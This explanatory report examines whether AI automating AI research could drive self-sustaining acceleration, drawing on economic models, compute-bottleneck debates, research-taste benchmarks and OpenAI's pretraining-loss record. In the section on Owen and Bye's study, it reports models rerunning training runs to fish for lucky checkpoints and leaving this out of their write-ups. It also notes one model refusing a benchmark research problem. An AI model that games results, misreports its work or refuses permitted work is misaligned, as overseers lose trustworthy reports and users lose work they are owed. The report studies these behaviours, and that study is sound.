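They also conclude that the effect is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the average since early 2025 may understate how much one more point raises it now. Chan and colleagues, who include AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite the calculation as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

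The 15% threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to 10-fold for all software improvements together. With 10-fold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the reported 9%. With 1.5-fold growth, it rises to about 42%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many AI coders, which would lower the return to research. In notes published by METR, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

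Even if the total passes 1, it may not stay there. AI will probably speed up some parts of AI development more than others. As in Amdahl's law, the slower parts then limit the total gain, and the loop weakens until AI improves those parts too. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could get much better at improving algorithms, where a program can check the results, while improving more slowly at work that is harder to measure. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while most of the economy changed little.

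### Passing the threshold unnoticed

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI research:

reproduction number = recursive gain × share that gets through ÷ hardening

Recursive gain is how much a small improvement in an AI system's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that gain is lost because people have to review the results, run the experiments and build the ideas into the next model. The share that gets through is the fraction that remains, from 0 to 1. Hardening is how much more difficult the same small improvement makes the next one.

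Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but only two-thirds of that gain takes effect, leaving 2%. If the next improvement is 1.6% harder to find, the reproduction number is 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, and the gains build on one another. If a shortage of reviewers halves the share that takes effect, the number falls to about 0.6 and each gain leads to a smaller one.

When all of the gain gets through, Burtsev's ratio equals r, with λ as the gain and β as the hardening. The extra factor, the share of the gain that gets through, is useful because a company's procedures can determine whether progress sustains itself. If r is 1.4 but only 60% of the gain gets through, the reproduction number is 0.84. People can remain part of the process without keeping the number below 1, as long as they pass on good results quickly.

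The ratio can pass 1 well before anyone sees progress speed up. When it is only slightly above 1, each round of improvement adds only slightly more than the last, and every round takes time. In Burtsev's equations, a small lead in research ability would take about 87 years to double through the loop if the ratio were 1.1, improvements took half a year to affect research, and the paper's starting assumptions about pace and difficulty held. If research moved ten times faster, doubling would take about 12 years. However fast research moved, doubling would take at least about 3.6 years unless the half-year delay also became shorter.

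The starting pace in that example is probably too slow, because Burtsev based it on surveys that put human-level AI around 2050. But at any pace, ratios near the threshold, such as 0.95 and 1.05, produce almost identical charts of capability over time.

Fast progress is equally weak evidence that the ratio exceeds 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its staff moves twice as fast but also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so the ratio stays the same. More compute has the same effect, unless it lets more of each improvement get through or shortens the delay.

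Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the combined ratio for each is 1.1. A company that measured only the effect of its own work would find 0.8 and miss the 0.3 from the other's.

Burtsev expects any period of self-sustaining progress to end within a given approach to AI, as the remaining improvements get harder to find. A new architecture or training method could then start another. The paper offers a framework for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't estimate where AI research stands today, because nobody has separate data on the gain, the share that gets through, and how quickly improvements get harder to find.

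### Easy gains first

A field's progress so far can look the same on a chart whether its remaining improvements are easy or hard for AI. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

h × e<sup>−p−a</sup> + (1 − h) × e<sup>−p</sup>

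Here h is the share of all apples within the robot's reach, p is people's effort multiplied by how quickly they find apples, and a is the same product for AI agents. Agents reduce only the first term.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples, and people have already picked half the apples evenly across the tree. An agent that clears the lower branches reduces the share left from 50% to 30%. This saves people a lot of work, about three-quarters as much as they have already done. But a second copy of the same agent has nothing left to pick. People then continue at the same percentage rate as before, starting with 30% of the apples left instead of 50%.

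Each new AI model therefore brings a single jump in progress, rather than the lasting acceleration implied by the models in earlier sections. Companies release new AI models so often that the jumps may still look like a smooth line on a chart.

Most of the evidence Cunningham and Shetty had in spring 2026 was consistent with this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them, but said they were not groundbreaking research. Google's AlphaEvolve made a key piece of code for training Gemini 23% faster and also freed 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. These are large savings for Google, but repeating the search on the same code would probably save much less.

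From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents could add the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before they got stuck. In METR's later NanoGPT test, extra agents also soon added little. Newer models get further, but Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

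The model allows for self-sustaining acceleration if the improvements an AI system finds also make AI better at finding more. Each gain in ability must then bring enough new improvements within reach to produce a larger gain. In terms of time horizons, doubling an AI system's horizon has to let it find improvements that more than double the horizon of the next system.

Whether software progress can sustain itself depends on the next few improvements available, whereas an r estimated from decades of human research is a historical average. Progress could accelerate even with an average below 1 if many easy improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents, and it could stall even with an average well above 1 if few do.

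Cunningham and Shetty expect the answer to differ between parts of AI development. Testing a new prompt, or a change to the software that lets a model use tools, takes little time and compute, so an agent can work through many small ideas. In pretraining, finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of both, so more of the remaining gains may depend on careful thought. People can also introduce ideas that make further improvements easier to reach. In November 2024, a person working on the NanoGPT speedrun borrowed an idea from image processing for connecting early layers of the network directly to later ones. It cut the training time by about 8%, and contributors built on it in later records.

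## Experiments: whether more thinking can replace compute

Software progress can sustain itself only if the extra AI researchers can do useful work. A million of them sharing a fixed number of machines could spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. They might instead choose their experiments better, run smaller ones, or work out some answers without running anything. Whether a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of research depends on how much compute these methods can save.

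### Why ideas have to be run

No theory predicts how much a given change to a language model will help. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and had to test them all to find the 20 or so that helped.

A test on a small model takes little compute, but it can mislead. A researcher might drop a new method because it needs 20% more compute than the old one in a test at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. But if its relative performance improved with scale as fast as the Transformer's did against the LSTM, it would be about 140 times as compute-efficient as the old method at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is an extreme case, because the Transformer was an exceptional invention. The opposite error also happens, when a trick that helps a small model is useless in a large one.

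Chance also makes small improvements hard to detect, because two runs of the same program that start from different random numbers end with slightly different scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1%, telling a real improvement of 0.5% from luck takes about 30 runs of each version. Some methods can't be tested on small models, such as reinforcement learning on problems that a small model never solves.

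Companies therefore test promising ideas again at larger sizes, which is expensive. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on the final training runs of its released models. That would pay for about nine tests per model at the size of a final run, 900 at 1% of that size, or 9,000 at 0.1%. The real numbers are lower because experiments didn't get all of that money.

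OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half of that still goes to research, research compute will cost around $25 billion. Experiments may take a smaller share of research compute than in 2024, because AI researchers now use so much compute themselves. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, but Epoch AI's figures don't separate experiments from final runs. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns in the field.

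Denain and Wu link OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments to its position at the frontier. A leading company has to find out which of many plausible directions work at scale. A follower can presumably skip some of that testing by starting from what others have published.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists use a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

F = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1−α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

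- F is research effort, which sets the pace of progress at a given difficulty of finding ideas.
- K is research compute and L is research labour, both relative to today, so that K, L and F all start at 1.
- α (alpha) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily labour replaces compute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost uses σ% more compute per researcher.

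When ρ is above 0, a company can keep increasing F with labour alone. When ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes F = K<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>, and more labour always helps, but each addition helps less. With α at 0.5, a hundred times the labour makes research ten times as fast.

When ρ is below 0, adding researchers without adding compute can speed up research only to a limit. As L grows, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, so research speed approaches α<sup>1/ρ</sup> × K. The table shows how many times faster than today research would go with the same compute and α at 0.5.

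| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 24 | 310 | about 1 million |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

If a company with 1,800 human researchers added the 1.8 million AI researchers from the earlier example, it would have about 1,000 times as much labour. At ρ = −0.5, its research would go less than four times as fast as before, which is almost the ceiling. At ρ = −0.05, its research would go 24 times as fast and could still speed up a great deal.

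So small differences in ρ decide the dispute, and they are very hard to detect in data from ordinary research. With ten times the labour, the values in the four rows range only from 2.3 to 3.2, and measurement errors in AI research are easily larger than that difference.

The weight on compute matters too. With ρ at −0.2, raising α from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8.

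A ceiling of 32 times today's pace would still allow very fast progress for a while, since a year's worth of today's research would take 11 days. But ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress on fixed hardware would speed up at first and then slow down.

### Borrowing a number from factories

Epoch AI argued in a blog post that ρ is probably low enough to stop a software explosion early. It had no estimate for AI research, so it used evidence from other parts of the economy, where labour and machines are often poor substitutes. It cited a 2014 paper by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that puts σ at 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of five or six times today's speed. Epoch AI concluded that at this value any acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

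Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He writes that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would mean ceilings between 2 and 100. He gives several reasons to expect ρ to be higher in AI research.

The factory estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. Nobody has checked the formula for a thousandfold change, and economists use it mainly because it is mathematically convenient. These are good reasons to distrust the factory figure, but they don't show that the true figure is higher.

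Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher values of ρ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later adapt their production methods to the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, whereas an industry takes decades. In the most extreme case, they could replace an experiment completely by thinking through the neural network's arithmetic. He doesn't consider that practical, and it wouldn't save compute, since AI researchers run on chips themselves.

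Factory data also show the effect of adding more workers of the same kind, which is little guide to the effect of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the case that ability matters is strong, because a better researcher gets more out of the same experiment. Research can therefore speed up without adding people to a crowded laboratory.

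Davidson's estimate of ρ depends most on his reply that the implied ceilings on the speed of progress are implausibly low. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, tune every part of its software and come up with much better ideas. Davidson finds it hard to believe that all this would make progress less than 10 times as fast, and he doubts even a limit of 30 times. He therefore estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and his argument rests on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers.

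Davidson also objects to the formula's assumption that the scarcest input holds back everything else. AI research has many routes to progress, such as better experiments at small scale, better software around a finished model, or models that generate their own training data. Researchers would move to whichever route needed the least compute. The objection is weaker if the routes that need little compute run out first.

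He puts the chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite bottlenecks, at 10 to 40%. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, software progress would take more than ten years to achieve that. Research would therefore have to average more than ten times its present speed, even if ideas did not get harder to find. That is impossible under the factory figure. With ρ = −0.2, it is possible if α is one-half but not if α is two-thirds, because the speedup then has a ceiling of 8.

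### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu replaced the factory data with figures from four AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the relative price halves and a company buys exactly twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1, and the split of its spending between compute and researchers stays the same. If it buys more than that, σ is above 1, which suggests that compute and researchers can readily replace each other.

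The estimate used 27 observations, one per company per year. The basic version gave a σ of 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute goes with about six times as much compute per researcher. With σ that high, a fixed stock of machines puts no ceiling on research.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

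The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. Companies shifted their spending from people towards compute. The basic version uses the price of a FLOP, which was falling, so companies were buying more of the input that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace people. The experiments version uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so fast. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on something that kept getting more expensive, which makes sense only if people couldn't replace it.

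Whitfill and Wu note that the basic version has better data, but they also give a reason to doubt it. σ fell to around zero when they added the size of training runs to the calculation, and it should have stayed about the same if raw compute were the right input.

The experiments version has its own serious weakness. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, one dollar of research compute for every three of training compute, and applied it to every company in every year. One of the two inputs, research compute divided by training compute, is therefore always one-third. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the ratio varies, since final runs took more than twice as large a share of research compute at MiniMax as at OpenAI. An error that stayed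 constant over time wouldn't affect the result, but the result would change if the ratio drifted as companies grew.

Most variations of the calculation kept the basic version above 1 and the experiments version below 1. Using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, gave 2.30 for the basic version and −0.01 for the experiments version. Starting in 2020 gave 1.49 and −0.77. But a different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the basic version to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would bring back a ceiling, at roughly 300 times today's speed with α at one-half.

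The study also treats all staff as interchangeable, includes people who do no research, and fills many gaps in its wage data from job advertisements. It is a useful first attempt to measure σ in the right industry, but it can't show whether there is a hard limit or no limit.

### Whether experiments get cheaper too

Ho and Whitfill took the middle case, ρ = 0, in the appendix to their 2025 article. With compute fixed, only the labour input to research can grow, so the returns to research, r, shrink to (1−α) × r. They estimated α from the share of research spending that goes to compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a compute share of 59%. The share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff, added those staff's equity and included more kinds of research compute. The middle of the range is roughly two-thirds.

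That cuts returns by a factor of three. The central estimates of r fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

They also estimated r for language models directly from company data. Efficiency had grown about 3-fold a year, OpenAI's compute 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. This puts r at about 0.95, falling to about 0.3 once compute stops growing. On these figures, progress by AI researchers on fixed hardware would slow down from the start.

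The calculation assumes that the value of a fixed stock of machines stays fixed. Davidson disputes this. Probably his best argument, which he had already made with Eth, is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Efficiency then multiplies both inputs. Doubling K and L together doubles F at any value of ρ, so substitution no longer matters and the threshold returns to r = 1.

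A sceptic can answer that researchers care about experiments on models close to the frontier. When algorithms improve, a company trains a better model with the same compute, so a test at 1% of the size of that training run takes as much compute as before. The number of such tests the company can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute, which better algorithms don't change.

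Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. Algorithms kept improving despite this. But some of the efficiency gains came from the growth of training runs itself, so measured progress could have held up even while discovering better algorithms became harder.

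The truth may be somewhere between the two positions, with experiments getting cheaper but more slowly than AI researchers do. A short extension of the formula shows how much depends on this. With α at two-thirds, r has to exceed these values for progress on fixed hardware to keep accelerating:

| Each time AI researchers become twice as cheap to run, experiments become | Threshold for r at ρ = 0 | Long-run threshold for r at ρ below 0 |
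|---|---|---|
| no cheaper | 3 | no value is enough |
| 1.4 times cheaper | 1.5 | 2 |
| twice as cheap | 1 | 1 |

The middle row doesn't clearly support either side, because the central estimates of r fall both above and below 1.5. Nor can ρ alone settle the matter. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, a very low ρ does no harm. If the compute per experiment doesn't fall at all, r must be 3 even when ρ = 0. The answer probably differs between kinds of research. A better training method reduces the compute needed for many small trials, but it does little for a company that needs to know whether a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will stay stable.

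### Getting more from each experiment

All these estimates come from human researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tests whether AI systems choose experiments that use compute well. It contains eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data, adapting an existing model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these problems secret so that future models can't learn them, but they published one that isn't in the test. The task is to pick the best 500 million tokens from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages to train a small model.

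The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard for that problem.

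If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier for that run is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, and scoring everyone on only the other seven gives it an average of 2.25. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a person.

The average multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models therefore reach an expert's result much faster, but their ability to go beyond it has improved much less.

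In the formula, this kind of skill multiplies K. Choosing experiments 2.3 times as well therefore raises a company's ceiling, for example from 32 to 74, whereas adding researchers only moves the company towards its ceiling. That supports Davidson's point about smarter researchers. But the multiplier measures time on one machine, and most of a company's experiments run side by side, so reaching a result in half the time on one H100 doesn't show that the company could do the same research with half as many machines.

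Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the effect of extra thinking by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It read more widely, predicted results in advance and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but each attempt cost 53% more in total. If costs build up evenly during an attempt, the model reached the same result with 28% less experimental compute for about 11% more money. The uncertainty range for the efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so extra thinking may have had no real effect. A company short of chips would also have to use some of them to generate the extra tokens.

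A model that could predict the outcome of an experiment wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 completed experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score won't change and the minimum error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. For now, they can rule out some bad ideas without testing them, but they still have to test most of the others.

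The test favored AI by giving every experiment a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the human experts never attempted the harder version.

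Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and found no inventions, meaning components that don't exist in the literature. The better attempts mostly combined known techniques, as did the human experts' submissions, none of which counted as an invention either. Beating an expert on these problems takes good judgement about which known method to try next, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little to develop a new one.

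Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent growth rate into two existing models of AI progress and call the results naive extrapolations. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the share of simulations in which better choice of experiments is enough to sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the self-improvement loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, it would not sustain itself whenever experiments took more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget was far from meeting those conditions, with two-fifths going to salaries and three-fifths to research compute.

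### Finding a method nobody had shown them

In the same month, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a much worse result for AI models as researchers. Owen and Bye asked whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one it had never seen.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model usually learns only whether its attempt succeeded. The paper they chose, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses richer feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed. The method shows the model this feedback next to its original attempt, and the model rates each word of the attempt again. Training then moves the model towards these better-informed ratings, so the model acts as its own teacher and doesn't have to generate new attempts for the lesson.

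Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. They had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques it already knew. But Sol's method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% at equal training time and counting only changes the rules allowed. Owen's full report gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which is effectively no improvement.

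Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The reruns waste compute, and so do the checks people have to make before they can trust the result. A milder form of the problem appeared in TasteVal. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, while the strongest human experts first measured how much identical runs differed and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

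Two newer models had probably seen the published paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of the human method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying out a known one well.

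The two studies can both be right, because they set different tasks. TasteVal measures how much compute a model needs to match an expert who has 40 hours on one chip, with a coding agent to do the programming. Combining known techniques is enough to succeed. Owen and Bye measure how close a model gets to a specific new method when it has to do everything itself. Prime Intellect found both patterns in its version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

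The studies also tested different models. Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models that tried to match the human method, and the growth rate in TasteVal suggests that a few months of progress make a large difference. Owen and Bye used only one problem, so a model might do much better or worse on another.

Sol and Fable 5 each had 75 times as many GPU-hours as an attempt in TasteVal, but the extra compute didn't make up for weak research. So compute is a poor substitute for good research, as well as the other way around. In 2026, good researchers were still the scarce input for inventing new methods. Compute becomes the limit only after AI systems get better at this work.

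The human standard was also much higher in Owen and Bye's test. The TasteVal experts each had a few days on an unfamiliar problem, whereas the published method was selected in hindsight from a whole field's work because it succeeded. Most research projects produce nothing as good. Nobody has tested how many human teams would find the method if given the same starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours.

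## What pretraining loss shows

TasteVal and Owen and Bye's experiment test AIs as researchers on small problems. If AI researchers were already speeding up progress inside the companies, each company's newest models should be improving faster than its older ones did. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss that seems to show this faster improvement, though more chips or a backlog of human research could also have caused it.

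### Why the yearly drops should shrink

To calculate loss, a developer checks the probability the model gave to each token in a test text, based on the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the developer enters the first three words and checks the probability of "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

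Loss usually follows the same kind of power law as the LSTM and Transformer curves:

loss = floor + k × C<sup>−b</sup>

Here C is effective compute, and k and b are constants that depend on the type of model and the test text. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve for Transformers with b = 0.093. On code, the floor comes from unpredictable details such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable.

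Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, as it did for the company that tripled both its chips and its efficiency. Each year then removes about 18% of the loss above the floor. If that loss starts at 0.50, it drops by 0.092 in the first year, 0.075 in the second and 0.061 in the third. For it to drop by 0.092 every year, effective compute would have to grow ninefold in the first year, 16-fold in the second and 42-fold in the third. So even if loss falls by only the same amount each year, effective compute is growing faster every year, as long as the curve keeps its shape.

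Small drops in loss can still matter a great deal. Du (2024) found that loss predicts performance on other tasks regardless of model size, and that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their loss falls below a threshold.

### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model before any reinforcement learning, using the same held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to stop at each limit until they can monitor their models well enough to go further.

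KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each one to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI averages over tokens and uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving long-open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
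| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 did almost three years earlier. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased OpenAI model. The exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later.

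METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The second slope is uncertain because the line covers only nine months and a handful of models. METR now puts the ratio between the slopes at four to ten, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

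### What a year's drop is worth

The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15, almost exactly one year's fall at the new pace. Rearranging the power law gives the growth in effective compute that would produce it:

multiple = [(0.91 − floor) ÷ (0.76 − floor)]<sup>1/b</sup>

With a floor of 0.4, the loss above the floor falls from 0.51 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.42. Raising that ratio to the power 1/0.093 gives about 42. The table shows the same calculation for other floors, and for a steeper curve with b = 0.15.

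| Assumed floor | Multiple if b = 0.093 | Multiple if b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1,200 | 80 |

Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor is. It must be above zero, and below 0.68 for models to reach the range he expects. Depending on where it falls between those limits, the gain could be anywhere from fivefold to more than a thousandfold. The exponent is also a guess, because Gundlach and colleagues measured theirs on much smaller models and different text.

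Before 2026, OpenAI's base models improved much more slowly than ordinary scaling would predict. By the same method, with b at 0.093, a loss falling by 0.022 a year from 0.91 corresponds to effective compute growing only 1.3-fold a year if the floor is zero, 1.6-fold if it is 0.4, and 2.2-fold if it is 0.6. Over the same period, the compute used in frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year, not counting gains from better methods.

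The new pace looks less dramatic next to that ordinary rate. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a loss of 0.91 would fall in the first year by 0.17 with a floor of zero, 0.09 with a floor of 0.4, and 0.06 with a floor of 0.6. METR measured a drop of 0.156, which is 0.9 to 2.7 times those amounts. The speedup is sevenfold mostly because progress in the earlier years was so slow.

OpenAI had the model that scored 0.76 about three and a half years after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. At ninefold a year, effective compute would have grown about 2,200-fold over that period, more than any multiple in the table. Unless the floor is above roughly 0.62, OpenAI's loss has fallen no faster since GPT-4 than it would have with steady growth at that rate. The loss barely changed for most of the period, and a faster fall later made up for the delay.

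Part of the flat stretch may have been deliberate, because a smaller base model costs less to serve and a company making its progress through reinforcement learning has less reason to build a bigger one. GPT-4.5 suggests that OpenAI could reach a lower loss in early 2025 when it was willing to train a very large model.

### Why the fall sped up

**More training compute** is the simplest explanation. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or 16-fold over the two years, while the loss of most of its base models barely moved. OpenAI could have made its pretraining runs 16 times larger by growing them in proportion to its total compute. With a floor of 0.4 and b at 0.093, the drop to 0.76 needs a 42-fold increase, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.6, which is about how much training methods have improved in an ordinary year. With a floor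 of 0.6, better methods would have to supply a factor of about 75, which would take roughly four years at threefold a year.

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of these models, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation properly. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If loss followed the old curve as compute rose, the added compute would explain the drop, but if it fell well below that curve, better methods or data would have to explain the rest.

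**Delayed human research** could account for both the flat years and the sudden drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to where METR's two lines meet. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for a large training run of three or four months on machines that were already available when OpenAI found a working recipe.

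gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out. It relies on public remarks and some guesses about which model is which. Even so, it fits the figures well, because a company that was catching up would have a long flat stretch followed by a fall that looks very steep by comparison.

**AI-assisted research** is the explanation that would matter most for self-improvement. The rapid growth of OpenAI's internal coding inference suggests that its models were doing far more of its research in 2026. But this explanation fits the first part of the fall poorly, because OpenAI must have settled much of the recipe for its early-2026 models during 2025, when agents were much weaker. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, made no real progress in METR's NanoGPT test.

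Pachocki also seems to place the main effect in the future. He compares it to mathematics, where solutions to open problems arrived one after another once OpenAI switched to the model that scored 0.76. According to the summary of his post in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a similar burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If AI had already caused most of the drop in 2026, he would have had good reason to say so as OpenAI's chief scientist. AI could still have contributed more to the later models than to the earlier ones.

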